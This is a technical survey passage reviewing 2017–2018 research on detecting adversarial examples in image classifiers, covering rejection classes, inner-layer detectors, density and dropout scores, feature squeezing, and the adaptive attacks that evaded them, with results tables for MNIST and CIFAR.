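In 2017 many researchers stopped trying to classify adversarial examples correctly and tried to detect them instead. A detector only has to flag an input as abnormal, which seems easier than finding its correct label. Like the specialist ensemble, which used patterns of wrong labels, most of the new detectors relied on a trait that the adversarial examples of the time seemed to share. Within months, two studies had tested a dozen of these detectors against attacks designed with full knowledge of how they worked. The attacks evaded every detector, though a few were noticeably harder to evade.

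### A rejection class trained on adversarial examples

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. This does not follow, since networks also misclassify some ordinary test images. For the attacks they tried, however, they could usually measure a difference, using a statistical test that estimates whether two batches of images come from the same source. With 50 MNIST images altered by the fast gradient sign method, the test detected the difference in all 200 trials.

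A test on batches can't pick out a single bad image, so Grosse and colleagues also built an augmented classifier:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Make adversarial examples for it from the training images.
3. Train a new network with one extra output. Two thirds of each training batch are ordinary images with their usual labels, and one third are adversarial examples labelled with the extra class.

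They tried the fast gradient sign method and the saliency map attack (JSMA) on MNIST. JSMA repeatedly picks the few pixels that most favour a target class and changes them a lot. When the rejection class was trained and tested on the same attack, it caught over 99% of the sign-method examples and 84% of the saliency map examples. It wrongly rejected about 0.5% of ordinary digits.

The results varied much more when the test attack differed from the training attack. A class trained on saliency map examples caught 96.6% of sign-method examples with an ε of 0.275, but a class trained on sign-method examples caught only 9.63% of saliency map examples, and the network mislabelled all the others. The sign method changes pixels all over the image by the same amount, so the network can probably learn an easy pattern without learning anything more general. The survey *Adversarial Examples* also criticises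 the design for needing data about an attack before training, which leaves it open to new attacks.

Grosse's group made its adversarial examples directly on the augmented network, so these were white-box attacks. But the sign method only pushes an image away from its correct label. If the easiest way to push an image of a 7 away from the label "7" is into the rejection class, the attack does that and fails. The saliency map attack avoided the rejection class as a target, which made it a somewhat better test, and it also succeeded more often.

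### A side network on the inner layers

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to an inner layer of an image classifier. The detector takes that layer's outputs and returns a probability that the image is adversarial. They froze the classifier's weights, made one adversarial example from each training image, and trained the detector to distinguish these from the originals.

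The classifier was a 32-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. Attaching the detector near the middle worked best against most attacks, but DeepFool examples were easier to detect from a later layer. Metzen and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy on equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images, so guessing would score 50%. The detector scored above 80% against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, even though people could not see the changes to the images.

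The choice of training examples also affected how well these detectors generalised. Detectors trained on small perturbations also recognised larger ones, but the reverse often failed. Similarly, a detector trained on the iterated sign method could recognise the one-step version, but not vice versa. Metzen and colleagues concluded that known attacks produce perturbations with regularities that a detector can learn. An attacker who knows about the detector has reason to avoid those regularities.

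They tested this themselves with an iterated attack on both networks:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α·[(1 − σ)·sign(∇L) + σ·sign(∇D)])

L is the classifier's loss for the correct label, and D is the detector's loss for the answer "adversarial". Raising them makes the classifier and the detector wrong, respectively, and σ sets the balance between these two aims. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4 and each pixel allowed to change by at most one brightness level, the detector did little better than chance, and the classifier's accuracy was still below 30%.

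Metzen and colleagues then retrained the detector on attacks of this kind, computing new ones for every batch with σ chosen at random. The retrained detector scored above 70% for every σ they tried. This is an improvement, but a score of 70% can mean that a detector misses 30% of attacks and wrongly flags 30% of ordinary images.

### Density and dropout

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) proposed the design closest to the over-generalisation hypothesis. They assumed that natural images occupy a thin surface in the space of all images and that adversarial examples lie off it, so a detector could look for inputs where training data are sparse.

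Pixel distance is a poor guide to such places, so they used the network's last hidden layer, where images of one class tend to lie close together. For an image x that the network assigns to class t, the score is:

K(x) = the sum over training images xᵢ of class t of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here φ(x) is the list of outputs of the last hidden layer, and σ (unrelated to the σ in Metzen's attack) sets how quickly a training image's contribution shrinks with distance. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 1 contributes 0.37 to the sum and one at distance 3 contributes about 0.0001. The score is therefore high only if the image has close neighbours among the training images of the class it was assigned. This method is called kernel density estimation.

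Feinman and colleagues expected density to miss adversarial examples that end up close to the wrong class, so they added a second score based on dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, normally to prevent overfitting. Feinman's group left it on afterwards and ran each image through the network 50 times, with different units switched off each time. The uncertainty score is:

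U(x) = (average of ‖y‖²) − ‖average of y‖²

The vector y is the softmax output of one run. If all the runs return the same output, U is 0. If half of them return (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), the average squared length is 1. The average output is (0.5, 0.5), which has a squared length of 0.5, so U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The idea is that a natural image keeps its label whichever units are missing, while an adversarial example depends on details of the full network.

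The two scores complemented each other. Some of the CIFAR-10 attacks continued well past the decision boundary, which made the network's confidence in the wrong label so high that only 4.0% of these examples had a higher uncertainty than the original image, but 98.8% had a lower density. A simple classifier that combined both scores reached an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. The AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless image, so 50% is chance. The harmless images included some with random noise, which makes this a harder test than one with clean images alone. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

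### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argued that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs and that attackers exploit the excess. Their system simplifies, or "squeezes", the image, runs the classifier on both the original and the squeezed version, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. It needs no second network and no adversarial training examples.

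One kind of squeezer reduces the number of brightness levels. At a depth of one bit, every pixel becomes black or white, so a change of 0.3 to a black MNIST pixel disappears. The other smooths the image, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, which removes isolated bright or dark spots. Reducing brightness levels is suited to use against attacks that change many pixels slightly, and smoothing against those that change a few pixels a lot.

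The system compares two softmax outputs by adding up the absolute differences between them. Suppose an altered cat picture gets 0.05 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.90 for truck, and its squeezed version gets 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The differences are 0.80, 0.05 and 0.85, so the score is 1.70 out of a possible 2. An ordinary picture should score close to 0. If the system uses several squeezers, it judges the picture by the largest score.

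The combined system detected 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false positives, when tested on eleven attacks by adversaries unaware of the detector. Xu and colleagues claimed only that the system would make an adaptive attack considerably more complicated, not that it would stop one.

He and colleagues ran that attack later the same year. Rounding to a few brightness levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so an ordinary attack has no useful gradient to follow. They instead computed gradients without the rounding, and after each step of the attack they checked whether the rounded image also fooled the network. The attack succeeded on every image tested. The table gives the average L2 distances.

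| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median smoothing | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Smoothing did not help. The combined detector looks weaker than one of its parts on CIFAR-10, probably because of a flaw in the search. An image that gets past the combined detector will usually fool the network at the reduced depth too, so 0.945 is likely an overestimate.

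He and colleagues call the changes small, which is fair for CIFAR-10. The adversarial images there had a lower average score than the originals (0.168 compared with 0.225). On MNIST, however, the distance of 4.76 is more than three times what is needed to fool an undefended network, which gives some support to Xu's more modest claim.

### Attacking classifier and detector as one model

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the designs by Grosse, Metzen and Feinman but not feature squeezing. Their main contribution was a method for attacking almost any detector.

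An N-class classifier and a detector together form a classifier with N + 1 outputs, the last of which means "reject". The attacker wants a nearby input whose largest output is a wrong class among the first N. Any strong attack on an ordinary classifier can search for such an input if the attacker can write the combined system as one function with useful gradients.

For Grosse's network there is nothing to write, because the rejection output already exists. For a separate detector, Carlini and Wagner kept the classifier's logits and added one more:

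rejection logit = (d(x) + 1) × (largest class logit)

The detector's raw score, d(x), is positive when it flags the image. Suppose an altered cat picture has logits of 2 for truck, 1 for cat and 0 for dog. If d is 0.5, the rejection logit is 1.5 × 2 = 3, which is the highest output, so the system rejects the picture. If the attacker lowers d to −0.5, the rejection logit is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the system accepts the picture as a truck. The formula works this way only when the largest class logit is positive. When "truck" has the highest of all N + 1 outputs, the picture has fooled both the classifier and the detector.

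They multiplied the two scores this way to keep the function close to linear. No value of the constant c in the Carlini–Wagner attack works well if the term it multiplies changes by several orders of magnitude during the attack, so combining the scores poorly can make a weak detector look strong.

### How the detectors did

All the attacks in the study used the L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner method with a chosen target class. The table's third column gives the result against an attacker who does not know about the detector. The last two columns give the average L2 distance to an adversarial example, first for an undefended network and then for a defended one when the attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector.

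| Detector | Data | Unaware attack | Undefended | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection class (Grosse) | MNIST | 98.5% detected | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Side network (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density (Feinman) | MNIST | detected, rate not given | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout (Feinman) | MNIST | 75% detected | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Blur with a 3 × 3 average | MNIST | 80% no longer misclassified | 2.05 | no increase |

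The rejection class shows how little an unaware test can mean. Carlini and Wagner trained it on examples from their own attack, and it then caught 98.5% of new ones made for the undefended network. About half of the remaining 1.5% even got their correct label. When they attacked the augmented network itself, they succeeded every time, and the average distance rose by only 10%. (On CIFAR-10 it had already failed the unaware test, with its 70% detection at 40% false positives.)

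The attacker didn't need the parameters either. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half, trained one augmented network on each half, and attacked the second network with examples made for the first. This adaptive transfer attack succeeded 98% of the time at an average distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither network had a rejection class.

Metzen's side network detected 99% of examples from the fast gradient sign method and the saliency map attack. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. They found the detector very sensitive to training settings, so a better version may exist. They describe training it on a fixed set of examples, so their adaptive result does not cover the retrained detector that had held up in Metzen's own test.

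Suppose again that one input in a thousand is adversarial, which makes 10 in 10,000. A detector with these rates would catch about 8 of them and also flag 28% of the 9,990 ordinary inputs, or 2,797. Only about one alarm in 350 would be a real attack. If the false positive rate were 1% and detection stayed at 81%, the detector would still raise about 100 false alarms while catching the same 8 attacks. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false positives, and preferably a curve of detection rates at every false positive rate. False alarms also weaken Xu and colleagues' argument that an online service could use detection to spot an attacker's failed attempts and block the account. At their 5% false positive rate, an honest user who submits 100 images would set off about five alarms.

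Several of the other detectors also failed before the attacker tried to evade them. Grosse's statistical test, which had needed only 50 images, failed to distinguish 100 of the new MNIST adversarial examples from ordinary digits, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 examples. A detector by Li and Li, which applies a chain of simple classifiers to the network's inner layers, had caught 80% of L-BFGS examples on ImageNet with no false positives. When Carlini and Wagner trained and tested it with their own attack, the full chain rejected 92% of ordinary MNIST images and 98% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

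Blurring failed because averaging each 3 × 3 block of pixels is the same operation as a convolutional layer. An attacker can add that layer to the front of the network and run the usual attack on the combined network.

### The dropout detector and a failed first attack

Dropout was the hardest of the ten detectors to defeat, and the only one that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. In the unaware test, it detected 95% of the adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, a higher rate than on MNIST.

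Their first adaptive attack added the uncertainty score U to the combined function described above, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples it produced. If they had stopped there, dropout would have looked like a partial success. But the attack was limited because U depends on softmax outputs instead of logits, so again no value of c worked.

They then dropped the uncertainty score from the attack altogether. U is small whenever all the random runs agree, so it is enough to make them agree on the wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner fixed K random choices of which units to switch off, which gives K ordinary networks, and minimised:

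‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·Σ gⱼ(x′)

Each gⱼ is the usual margin loss for network j and the target class. If enough of these networks assign the input to the target class, a network with a new random choice of units very probably will too. The attack fooled the detector 98% of the time. It needed an average distance of 3.68 on MNIST, at which the changes start to become visible, and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, at which they remain invisible. The CIFAR-10 distance is about five times the distance needed for an undefended network, by far the largest relative increase on that dataset.

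Carlini and Wagner explained the increase by comparing it with transfer. An attacker who can't predict which units dropout will remove has to fool many slightly different networks at once, much like an attacker who can't see the target's parameters. They considered randomness the most promising direction for later work. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) found that the score itself has gaps, regions where dropout gives low uncertainty although a full Bayesian treatment would not.

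### Combining three detectors

If each detector catches different attacks, several together might catch them all. Warren He and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by combining Metzen's side network, Feinman's density score, and a detector by Gong, Wang and Ku, a separate network trained to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones. The system rejected an image if any of the three flagged it.

The attack stays almost the same, except that the largest of the three detector scores replaces d(x) in the combined function. When the attack pushes that score below zero, none of the detectors flags the input. The average L2 distance rose from 0.11 for the undefended network to 0.18, a change still too small to see.

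He and colleagues also made adversarial examples to evade one detector at a time and tested them on the others. Those made against Gong's detector got past Metzen's 43% of the time, and those made against Metzen's got past Gong's 51% of the time. Both kinds got past the density score over 90% of the time, so on CIFAR-10 the third detector added almost nothing. A combination of detectors with less in common might do better, but these results give no reason to assume that combining weak detectors produces a strong one.

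### Density, border pixels and over-generalisation

The weakness of the density score on CIFAR-10 matters for the over-generalisation hypothesis, which requires adversarial examples to lie outside the regions occupied by the training data. Density in the last hidden layer is one way to define those regions. Carlini and Wagner computed the score for each test image and for the closest adversarial example they could find. In 80% of cases, the adversarial example scored higher, meaning that by this measure it was more typical of the wrong class than the original was of the right one. Any threshold that accepts the original in those cases must also accept the adversarial example.

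Feinman's group had found the opposite on the same dataset. With a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that changes as few pixels as possible, 92.4% of the adversarial examples had a lower density than their originals. Those changes were much larger, with an average L2 distance of 2.70, but their size probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Iterated examples that stopped at the decision boundary had an average distance of only 0.48, and 76.4% of them also had a lower density. The two groups also used different networks, with accuracies of 82.6% and 91.5%, and nobody varied one factor at a time. The comparison does show that low density is not a general property of adversarial examples.

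The hypothesis can still be defended. The logits are a linear function of the last hidden layer, so an attack that raises the logit for "truck" moves the image's features in a direction that trucks share. A high density in that layer could mean that the earlier layers have mapped an unfamiliar image onto familiar features, and the image itself might still be outside the region that the training data cover. This defence is reasonable, but accepting it means no longer using the last hidden layer to measure coverage, which rules out Feinman's detector.

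Hendrycks and Gimpel appeared to have found a way to detect adversarial examples on MNIST. They used principal component analysis, which re-describes images in terms of new directions, ordered by how much the training images vary along each. Adversarial digits differed clearly from real ones in the last of these directions, where real digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the result but found that it had a trivial cause. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the picture, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 directions consist almost entirely of these pixels, and a typical attack brightens them slightly.

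These adversarial examples were out-of-distribution because their faintly grey borders were unlike anything in the training set. But the grey border doesn't cause the misclassification, since an attacker can leave the border unchanged and still fool the network. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference between adversarial and normal images disappeared. A detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs can therefore catch adversarial examples for a reason unrelated to the misclassification, in which case its success would be little evidence of what caused the error.

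Most of the 2017 detectors learned to recognise particular attacks, a much narrower task than recognising all unfamiliar inputs. Grosse and colleagues considered the broader task. They wrote that one could, in theory, avoid any assumptions about the attacker by training the rejection class on samples from the whole input space outside the regions of the known classes, but they judged this infeasible in practice.

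## 2018: A rejection class trained without adversarial examples

Grosse's group had judged it infeasible to sample the whole space outside the known classes. In February 2018, Abbasi and Gagné tried a simple approximation in the workshop paper that stated the over-generalisation hypothesis. They added a rejection class to an ordinary network and trained that class on public datasets of images from outside the known classes, without any adversarial examples.

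For MNIST they used NotMNIST, a set of 18,724 greyscale pictures of the letters A to J in many fonts. For CIFAR-10 they used CIFAR-100 without the overlapping classes. Networks without a rejection class had an average confidence of about 86% on the letters and 91% on the CIFAR-100 images. Networks with one rejected 99.96% of the test letters and 95.36% of the CIFAR-100 test images. These networks also rejected 65% of the one-step adversarial digits that Abbasi and Gagné had made on another network, and 30% of the equivalent CIFAR-10 images.

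In a longer paper that August, Abbasi and colleagues added a second kind of training image for the rejection class, a rule for choosing the first kind, a third dataset and three more attacks.

### Choosing the outliers

Abbasi and colleagues showed that the choice of rejection points matters by training the same small network on the two-moons problem with three different sets. With points along the boundary between the crescents, the network rejected only a narrow strip there and assigned the rest of the empty plane to the two classes. With a compact cluster next to one crescent, it rejected only the area around the cluster. It rejected most of the empty plane only when the points were spread all around both crescents.

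Nobody can look at a space of 3,072 dimensions to see which of these patterns a collection of photographs follows. The longer paper therefore offers an indirect check:

1. Train a plain network on the ordinary data.
2. Run the candidate outliers through it and note which class it confidently assigns to each.
3. Draw a histogram of the number of outliers per class.
4. Prefer the collection with the flattest histogram.

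If 10,000 candidate outliers were spread perfectly evenly over ten classes, the network would assign 1,000 to each. A CIFAR-10 network put most SVHN house numbers into five of its ten classes, but spread CIFAR-100 images more evenly. For a CIFAR-100 network, TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, was spread more evenly than LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. If the network classifies no outlier as "truck", training on that collection doesn't push it to shrink the region it assigns to trucks.

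The histogram shows how many images receive each label, but not where they lie within each class's region. A collection could have 1,000 images in every class, all crowded into one corner of each region. Abbasi and colleagues also judged flatness by eye, without a numerical cut-off. Abbasi's doctoral thesis, *Toward Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2020), later replaced the histogram with numerical measures that also take position into account.

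### Half-and-half blends

Most natural outliers are far from any training image, whereas adversarial examples are close to one. The second source of training images was meant to fill the gaps between classes. Each is a blend of two ordinary images:

x′ = αxᵢ + (1 − α)xⱼ, with α = 0.5

Here xᵢ is a training image and xⱼ is its nearest neighbour from another class. If a pixel is 0.9 in a handwritten 4 and 0.1 in a similar 9, it becomes 0.5 in the blend. Abbasi and colleagues searched for the neighbour in the feature space of a plain network, meaning the outputs of one of its last layers. For CIFAR-10, the search compares 512 numbers per image instead of 3,072 pixel values, and it tends to pair images with similar content.

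Abbasi and colleagues introduced the blends in an April 2018 paper. They reasoned that an adversarial example contains visible features of its true class and hardly visible features of the wrong one, and that a blend also contains features of two classes but takes much less computation to make. They kept α at 0.5 because a more lopsided blend looks too much like an ordinary image. Training on lopsided blends lowered accuracy and raised the false positive rate.

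The blends only loosely resemble adversarial examples. If two CIFAR-10 photographs differ by 0.2 at every value, they are 11.1 apart in L2 distance, so their blend is 5.5 from each. Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples for random targets were on average 0.33 from their originals. A CIFAR-10 blend therefore lies between two classes but not near any particular image. MNIST pairs are more alike, and Abbasi says the MNIST blends look only mildly altered, while the CIFAR-10 blends look very distorted.

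The longer paper used these training sets:

| Task | Ordinary images | Natural outliers | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 10,000 from NotMNIST | 15,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 15,000 from CIFAR-100 | 15,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 15,000 from TinyImageNet | 15,000 |

The workshop paper had used 30,000 natural outliers for CIFAR-10 and no blends. In both versions, the CIFAR-10 rejection class had 30,000 training images, six times as many as each ordinary class. For CIFAR-100, the rejection class was sixty times as large as each ordinary class, which had 500 images. The April paper warns that a very large rejection class causes more mistakes on ordinary images, while a very small one gives little protection.

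### Transfer tests on CIFAR-10

Abbasi and colleagues generated the adversarial examples on a plain network and tested them on other networks of the same design, with and without a rejection class. These were all unaware transfer attacks. They started from test images that the attacked network classified correctly, using 2,000 for most methods. The Carlini–Wagner attack was too slow to run on 2,000 images, so they used 100 and targeted two wrong classes for each, the second most likely and the least likely, which gave 200 examples.

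The table shows the results for the network trained on both natural outliers and blends. The last column is the share of accepted examples that got a wrong label, calculated from the three columns before it.

| Input | Plain network, error | Accuracy | Rejected | Error | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 9.47% | 86.65% | 8.74% | 4.61% | 5.1% |
| One-step sign | 63.84% | 29.50% | 45.11% | 25.39% | 46.3% |
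| Iterated sign | 48.81% | 50.28% | 24.76% | 24.96% | 33.2% |
| Targeted one-step sign | 63.76% | 24.35% | 51.33% | 24.32% | 50.0% |
| DeepFool | 43.18% | 42.81% | 40.26% | 16.93% | 28.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 57.50% | 39.00% | 39.50% | 21.50% | 35.5% |

The error rate fell by about half or more against every attack, although the network had not trained on any of them. This was a strong result for the period, when most detectors had learned to recognise one particular attack. The Carlini–Wagner test used only 200 examples, but mistakes fell from 115 to 43, and the sampling error on the second figure is only about six percentage points either way.

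The last column matters most to someone who uses the system, because they see only the labels it returns. Of all the Carlini–Wagner examples, the network accepted 60.5% and mislabelled 21.5%, so 35.5% of the labels it returned were wrong (21.5/60.5). On targeted one-step examples, only half of the returned labels were right. If the network had rejected examples at random, the error among the accepted ones would have stayed at the plain network's level. The actual error was 14 to 22 points lower, so the network mainly rejected examples it would otherwise have mislabelled.

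The augmented network also rejected some adversarial examples that would not have fooled the plain network. The plain network correctly labelled 56.82% of the DeepFool examples, because such small changes often fail to transfer. The augmented network correctly labelled only 42.81%, so roughly a third of its DeepFool rejections replaced correct answers. It also rejected 8.74% of clean images, far above the 1% false positive rate at which Carlini and Wagner recommended testing detectors.

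How well the attacks transfer depends on the tester's choice of confidence margin and substitute network. For the Carlini–Wagner examples, Abbasi's group set the confidence margin κ to 10 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on MNIST. A plain MNIST network labelled 22.49% of the examples correctly at κ = 20 but 97% at κ = 0, so testing at κ = 0 would have left almost no errors for a defence to prevent. In the workshop paper, the one-step CIFAR-10 examples came from a network of a different design and fooled the plain network 47.60% of the time rather than 63.84%.

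### MNIST and CIFAR-100

The table gives the error rates on the other two datasets, again with natural outliers and blends together.

| Attack | MNIST, plain | MNIST, rejection class | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, rejection class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step sign | 64.86% | 0.07% | 32.33% | 13.10% |
| Iterated sign | 74.10% | 0.09% | 77.80% | 37.45% |
| Targeted one-step sign | 80.01% | 0.00% | 40.07% | 16.06% |
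| DeepFool | 98.11% | 4.80% | 22.80% | 18.41% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 77.51% | 15.01% | 25.50% | 14.00% |

The MNIST results look almost perfect, and adding the rejection class barely changed accuracy on clean digits, which went from 99.50% to 99.48%, with 0.08% rejected. But MNIST has misled researchers before, and the network may simply have learned to reject grey pixels. Real digits are nearly pure black and white, while a sign attack with an ε of 0.2 fills the image with grey, and a blend is grey wherever its two digits differ. The 2017 detector based on principal components had responded to grey borders in much the same way. The 2018 papers did not test whether the network was relying on grey pixels.

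The results on CIFAR-100 were less encouraging. Clean accuracy fell from 75.52% to 73.37%, with 5.02% of clean images rejected. The network rejected 45.75% of the examples from the iterated sign attack, but mislabelled 69% of those it accepted. It did little better than chance against DeepFool, rejecting 15.32% of the examples. Rejecting the same share at random would have reduced the plain network's error from 22.80% to 19.3%, while the actual error was 18.41%.

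Some of the published numbers contradict each other. For the MNIST network trained on natural outliers alone, the workshop paper gives an error of 2.91% on targeted one-step examples, with 1.17% classified correctly and 95.92% rejected. The longer paper gives the same accuracy and rejection rate but an error of 0.37%, which Abbasi repeats in the thesis. This must be a misprint, because the three rates sum to 100% only if the error is 2.91%. Two of the papers give the plain network's one-step error on MNIST as 65.86%, next to an accuracy of 35.14%. The table above uses the April paper's 64.86%, because that error and the accuracy sum to 100%.

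A third mistake is in the main table of the longer paper, which gives an error of 11.76% on targeted one-step examples for CIFAR-100 with natural outliers alone. The appendix gives 18.01% for the same network, and only this number is consistent with the other two rates. With the corrected number, adding blends helped slightly rather than making things worse.

### What each kind of training image contributed

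Abbasi and colleagues also trained the rejection class on natural outliers alone, on blends alone, and on adversarial examples from the iterated sign attack, as Grosse might have done. These comparisons are more informative about the over-generalisation hypothesis than the main results. The table shows rejection rates, so higher is better. "Outliers" are test images from the collection that supplied the natural outliers.

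| Rejection class trained on | MNIST: outliers | MNIST: DeepFool | CIFAR-10: outliers | CIFAR-10: one-step sign | CIFAR-10: DeepFool | CIFAR-10: Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural outliers | 99.96% | 4.72% | 95.36% | 36.81% | 33.20% | 18.5% |
| Blends | 47.97% | 78.06% | 5.00% | 6.93% | 5.16% | 8.0% |
| Both | 99.98% | 89.84% | 96.21% | 45.11% | 40.26% | 39.5% |
| Iterated sign examples | 80.75% | 35.66% | 0.82% | 100% | 14.12% | 1.5% |

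The two MNIST columns are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. A network that rejected almost every letter accepted more than 95% of the DeepFool digits and mislabelled 83.83% of them. The network trained on blends accepted half the letters but rejected most of the DeepFool digits. If adversarial examples were just another kind of unfamiliar input, the network that was good at rejecting letters should have been good at rejecting DeepFool digits too.

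Letters may cover only part of the space of unfamiliar images, while blends cover another part, closer to the digits. This is a reasonable defence of the hypothesis, and roughly why Abbasi and colleagues combined the two. But it changes the claim from "train on unfamiliar images" to "train on images that lie where adversarial examples lie", which is closer to what Grosse and Metzen had done.

The results on CIFAR-10 support the hypothesis better. Training with natural outliers alone raised the rejection rate for every attack well above the 5.69% measured on clean images, while training with blends alone had very little effect. Photographs of unrelated objects thus helped the network reject adversarial images, even though nothing in the training data resembled an attack. The effect was only partial, since the same network rejected 95% of the CIFAR-100 images but only 13% of the iterated sign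 examples.

A further experiment in the thesis suggests that distance is the explanation. Abbasi made one-step examples from 5,000 training images each of SVHN and CIFAR-10 and varied ε. As ε grew, the error of the plain networks rose, while the error of networks with a well-chosen rejection class approached zero. Larger changes moved the examples further from the training images in feature space, and the networks rejected them once they were about as far away as the natural outliers. So this kind of rejection class works best against large, visible changes, which are the least troubling.

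Training on iterated sign examples gave much the same result as it had for the 2017 detectors. The network rejected every example from all three sign attacks on CIFAR-10 but almost none from the Carlini–Wagner attack. Its average error over the five attacks was lower than the combined network's (18.67% against 22.62%), but only because three of the five are near-duplicate sign attacks. Attackers who target such a rejection class directly can evade it anyway, as Carlini and Wagner had shown with Grosse's.

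### Did the histogram pick the right outliers?

To test the selection rule, Abbasi's group trained a CIFAR-10 network with SVHN house numbers as its only outlier set. It rejected 99.94% of new house numbers, but only 3.82% of the CIFAR-100 images and none of the LSUN scenes. It also rejected none of the one-step sign examples, 0.05% of the DeepFool examples and 7% of the Carlini–Wagner ones. The network had learned to recognise house numbers, just as Nguyen's retrained network had learned to recognise the output of one image generator. A CIFAR-100 network trained with LSUN rejected only 2.76% of the one-step examples, compared with about 34% for the one trained with TinyImageNet.

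The choice of outliers clearly matters a great deal, but it is less clear that a flat histogram makes a set good. The test covers only two pairs of collections, and the better collection also differed from the worse one in other ways. CIFAR-100 has dozens of kinds of object, while SVHN has only digits, and CIFAR-100's photographs look much more like those in CIFAR-10. Variety or similarity could explain the result just as well as evenness. A cleaner test would compare an even and an uneven sample drawn from one large collection.

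The longer paper also compares the augmented networks with two other methods on datasets not used in training. One is OpenMax, and the other is a "calibrated" network, which learns to give low-confidence predictions on artificial outliers made by a generator. The table gives rejection rates. OpenMax and the calibrated network both ran at a false positive rate of 10%, slightly higher than that of the augmented networks.

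| Network | Unfamiliar images | Rejection class | OpenMax | Calibrated network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 87.49% | 59.00% | 64.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 92.29% | 45.37% | 25.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 84.80% | 68.34% | 72.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 99.99% | 73.23% | did not train |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 16.25% | 62.40% | did not train |

Four of these five results are very good and support the claim that a rejection class can generalise beyond its training images. The last is a failure, because the CIFAR-100 network assigned 67.75% of the house numbers to a known class with more than 50% confidence, although the flatter histogram had suggested that its outlier set was the better one. Blends did not help either, since the version without them had rejected 23.61%.

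A defender could not have predicted this from the other results. The CIFAR-10 network rejected 92% of house numbers although it had not trained on them, and the CIFAR-100 network rejected almost every LSUN scene. Over-generalisation had shrunk in some directions but persisted in others, and a defender could find out which only by testing.

Abbasi and colleagues also plotted the networks' feature spaces, reduced to three dimensions. Outliers and one-step adversarial examples were mixed in with ordinary images in the plain CIFAR-10 network, but mostly formed a separate group in the augmented one. OpenMax and Feinman's density score use the features of an ordinary network unchanged, whereas a rejection class changes the features during training, which may be its main advantage. The plots add little to the rejection rates, since they show selected images and only three of several hundred dimensions.

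### The comparison with a confidence threshold

The simplest alternative to a rejection class is to reject any image on which a plain network's confidence falls below a threshold. A fair comparison would set the threshold so that the plain network also rejects 8.74% of clean CIFAR-10 images, then count mistakes on the same adversarial examples. The main table of the longer paper lacks this baseline. Its plain networks accept every image, so some of the improvement may come merely from being able to reject images.

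Thresholds should work fairly well against DeepFool, whose examples stop just past the decision boundary, and badly against Carlini–Wagner examples made with κ = 10, which the substitute network classifies with over 99.9% confidence.

The thesis's tests of the specialist ensemble allow a rough comparison. In them, Abbasi applied thresholds to a single plain network and to a group of five. The comparison uses the share of clean images that a system either mislabels or rejects despite having the right label. For the rejection class, this share is at most 4.61% + 8.74% = 13.35%.

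| System on CIFAR-10 | Cost on clean images | One-step sign | Targeted one-step sign | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain network, threshold | 12.11% | 59.37% | 23.47% | 28.81% | 51.5% |
| Five plain networks, threshold | 13.79% or 18.5% | 36.59% | 8.37% | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| Rejection class | at most 13.35% | 25.39% | 24.32% | 16.93% | 21.5% |

This comparison is uneven because the networks and the adversarial examples were different, the Carlini–Wagner examples in the thesis used κ = 40, and Abbasi chose the thresholds to suit the attacks, which a defender could not do. With those reservations, the rejection class looks better than a threshold on one network against three of the four attacks. Five ordinary networks with a threshold look better than the rejection class against three of the four, but they need five times the computation and sometimes do worse on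 clean images. The comparison would be worth repeating on equal terms.

Abbasi and colleagues say that having no threshold is an advantage of their method, and it is for a user who cannot tune one. They also say that curves of detection against false positives are irrelevant to their method, but this is wrong, because a defender can add a constant to the rejection class's logit. If "truck" has a logit of 3 and rejection has 2.5, the network accepts the image, but if the defender adds 1 to the rejection logit, the network rejects it. Varying the constant gives the whole curve, including the detection rate at 1% false positives.

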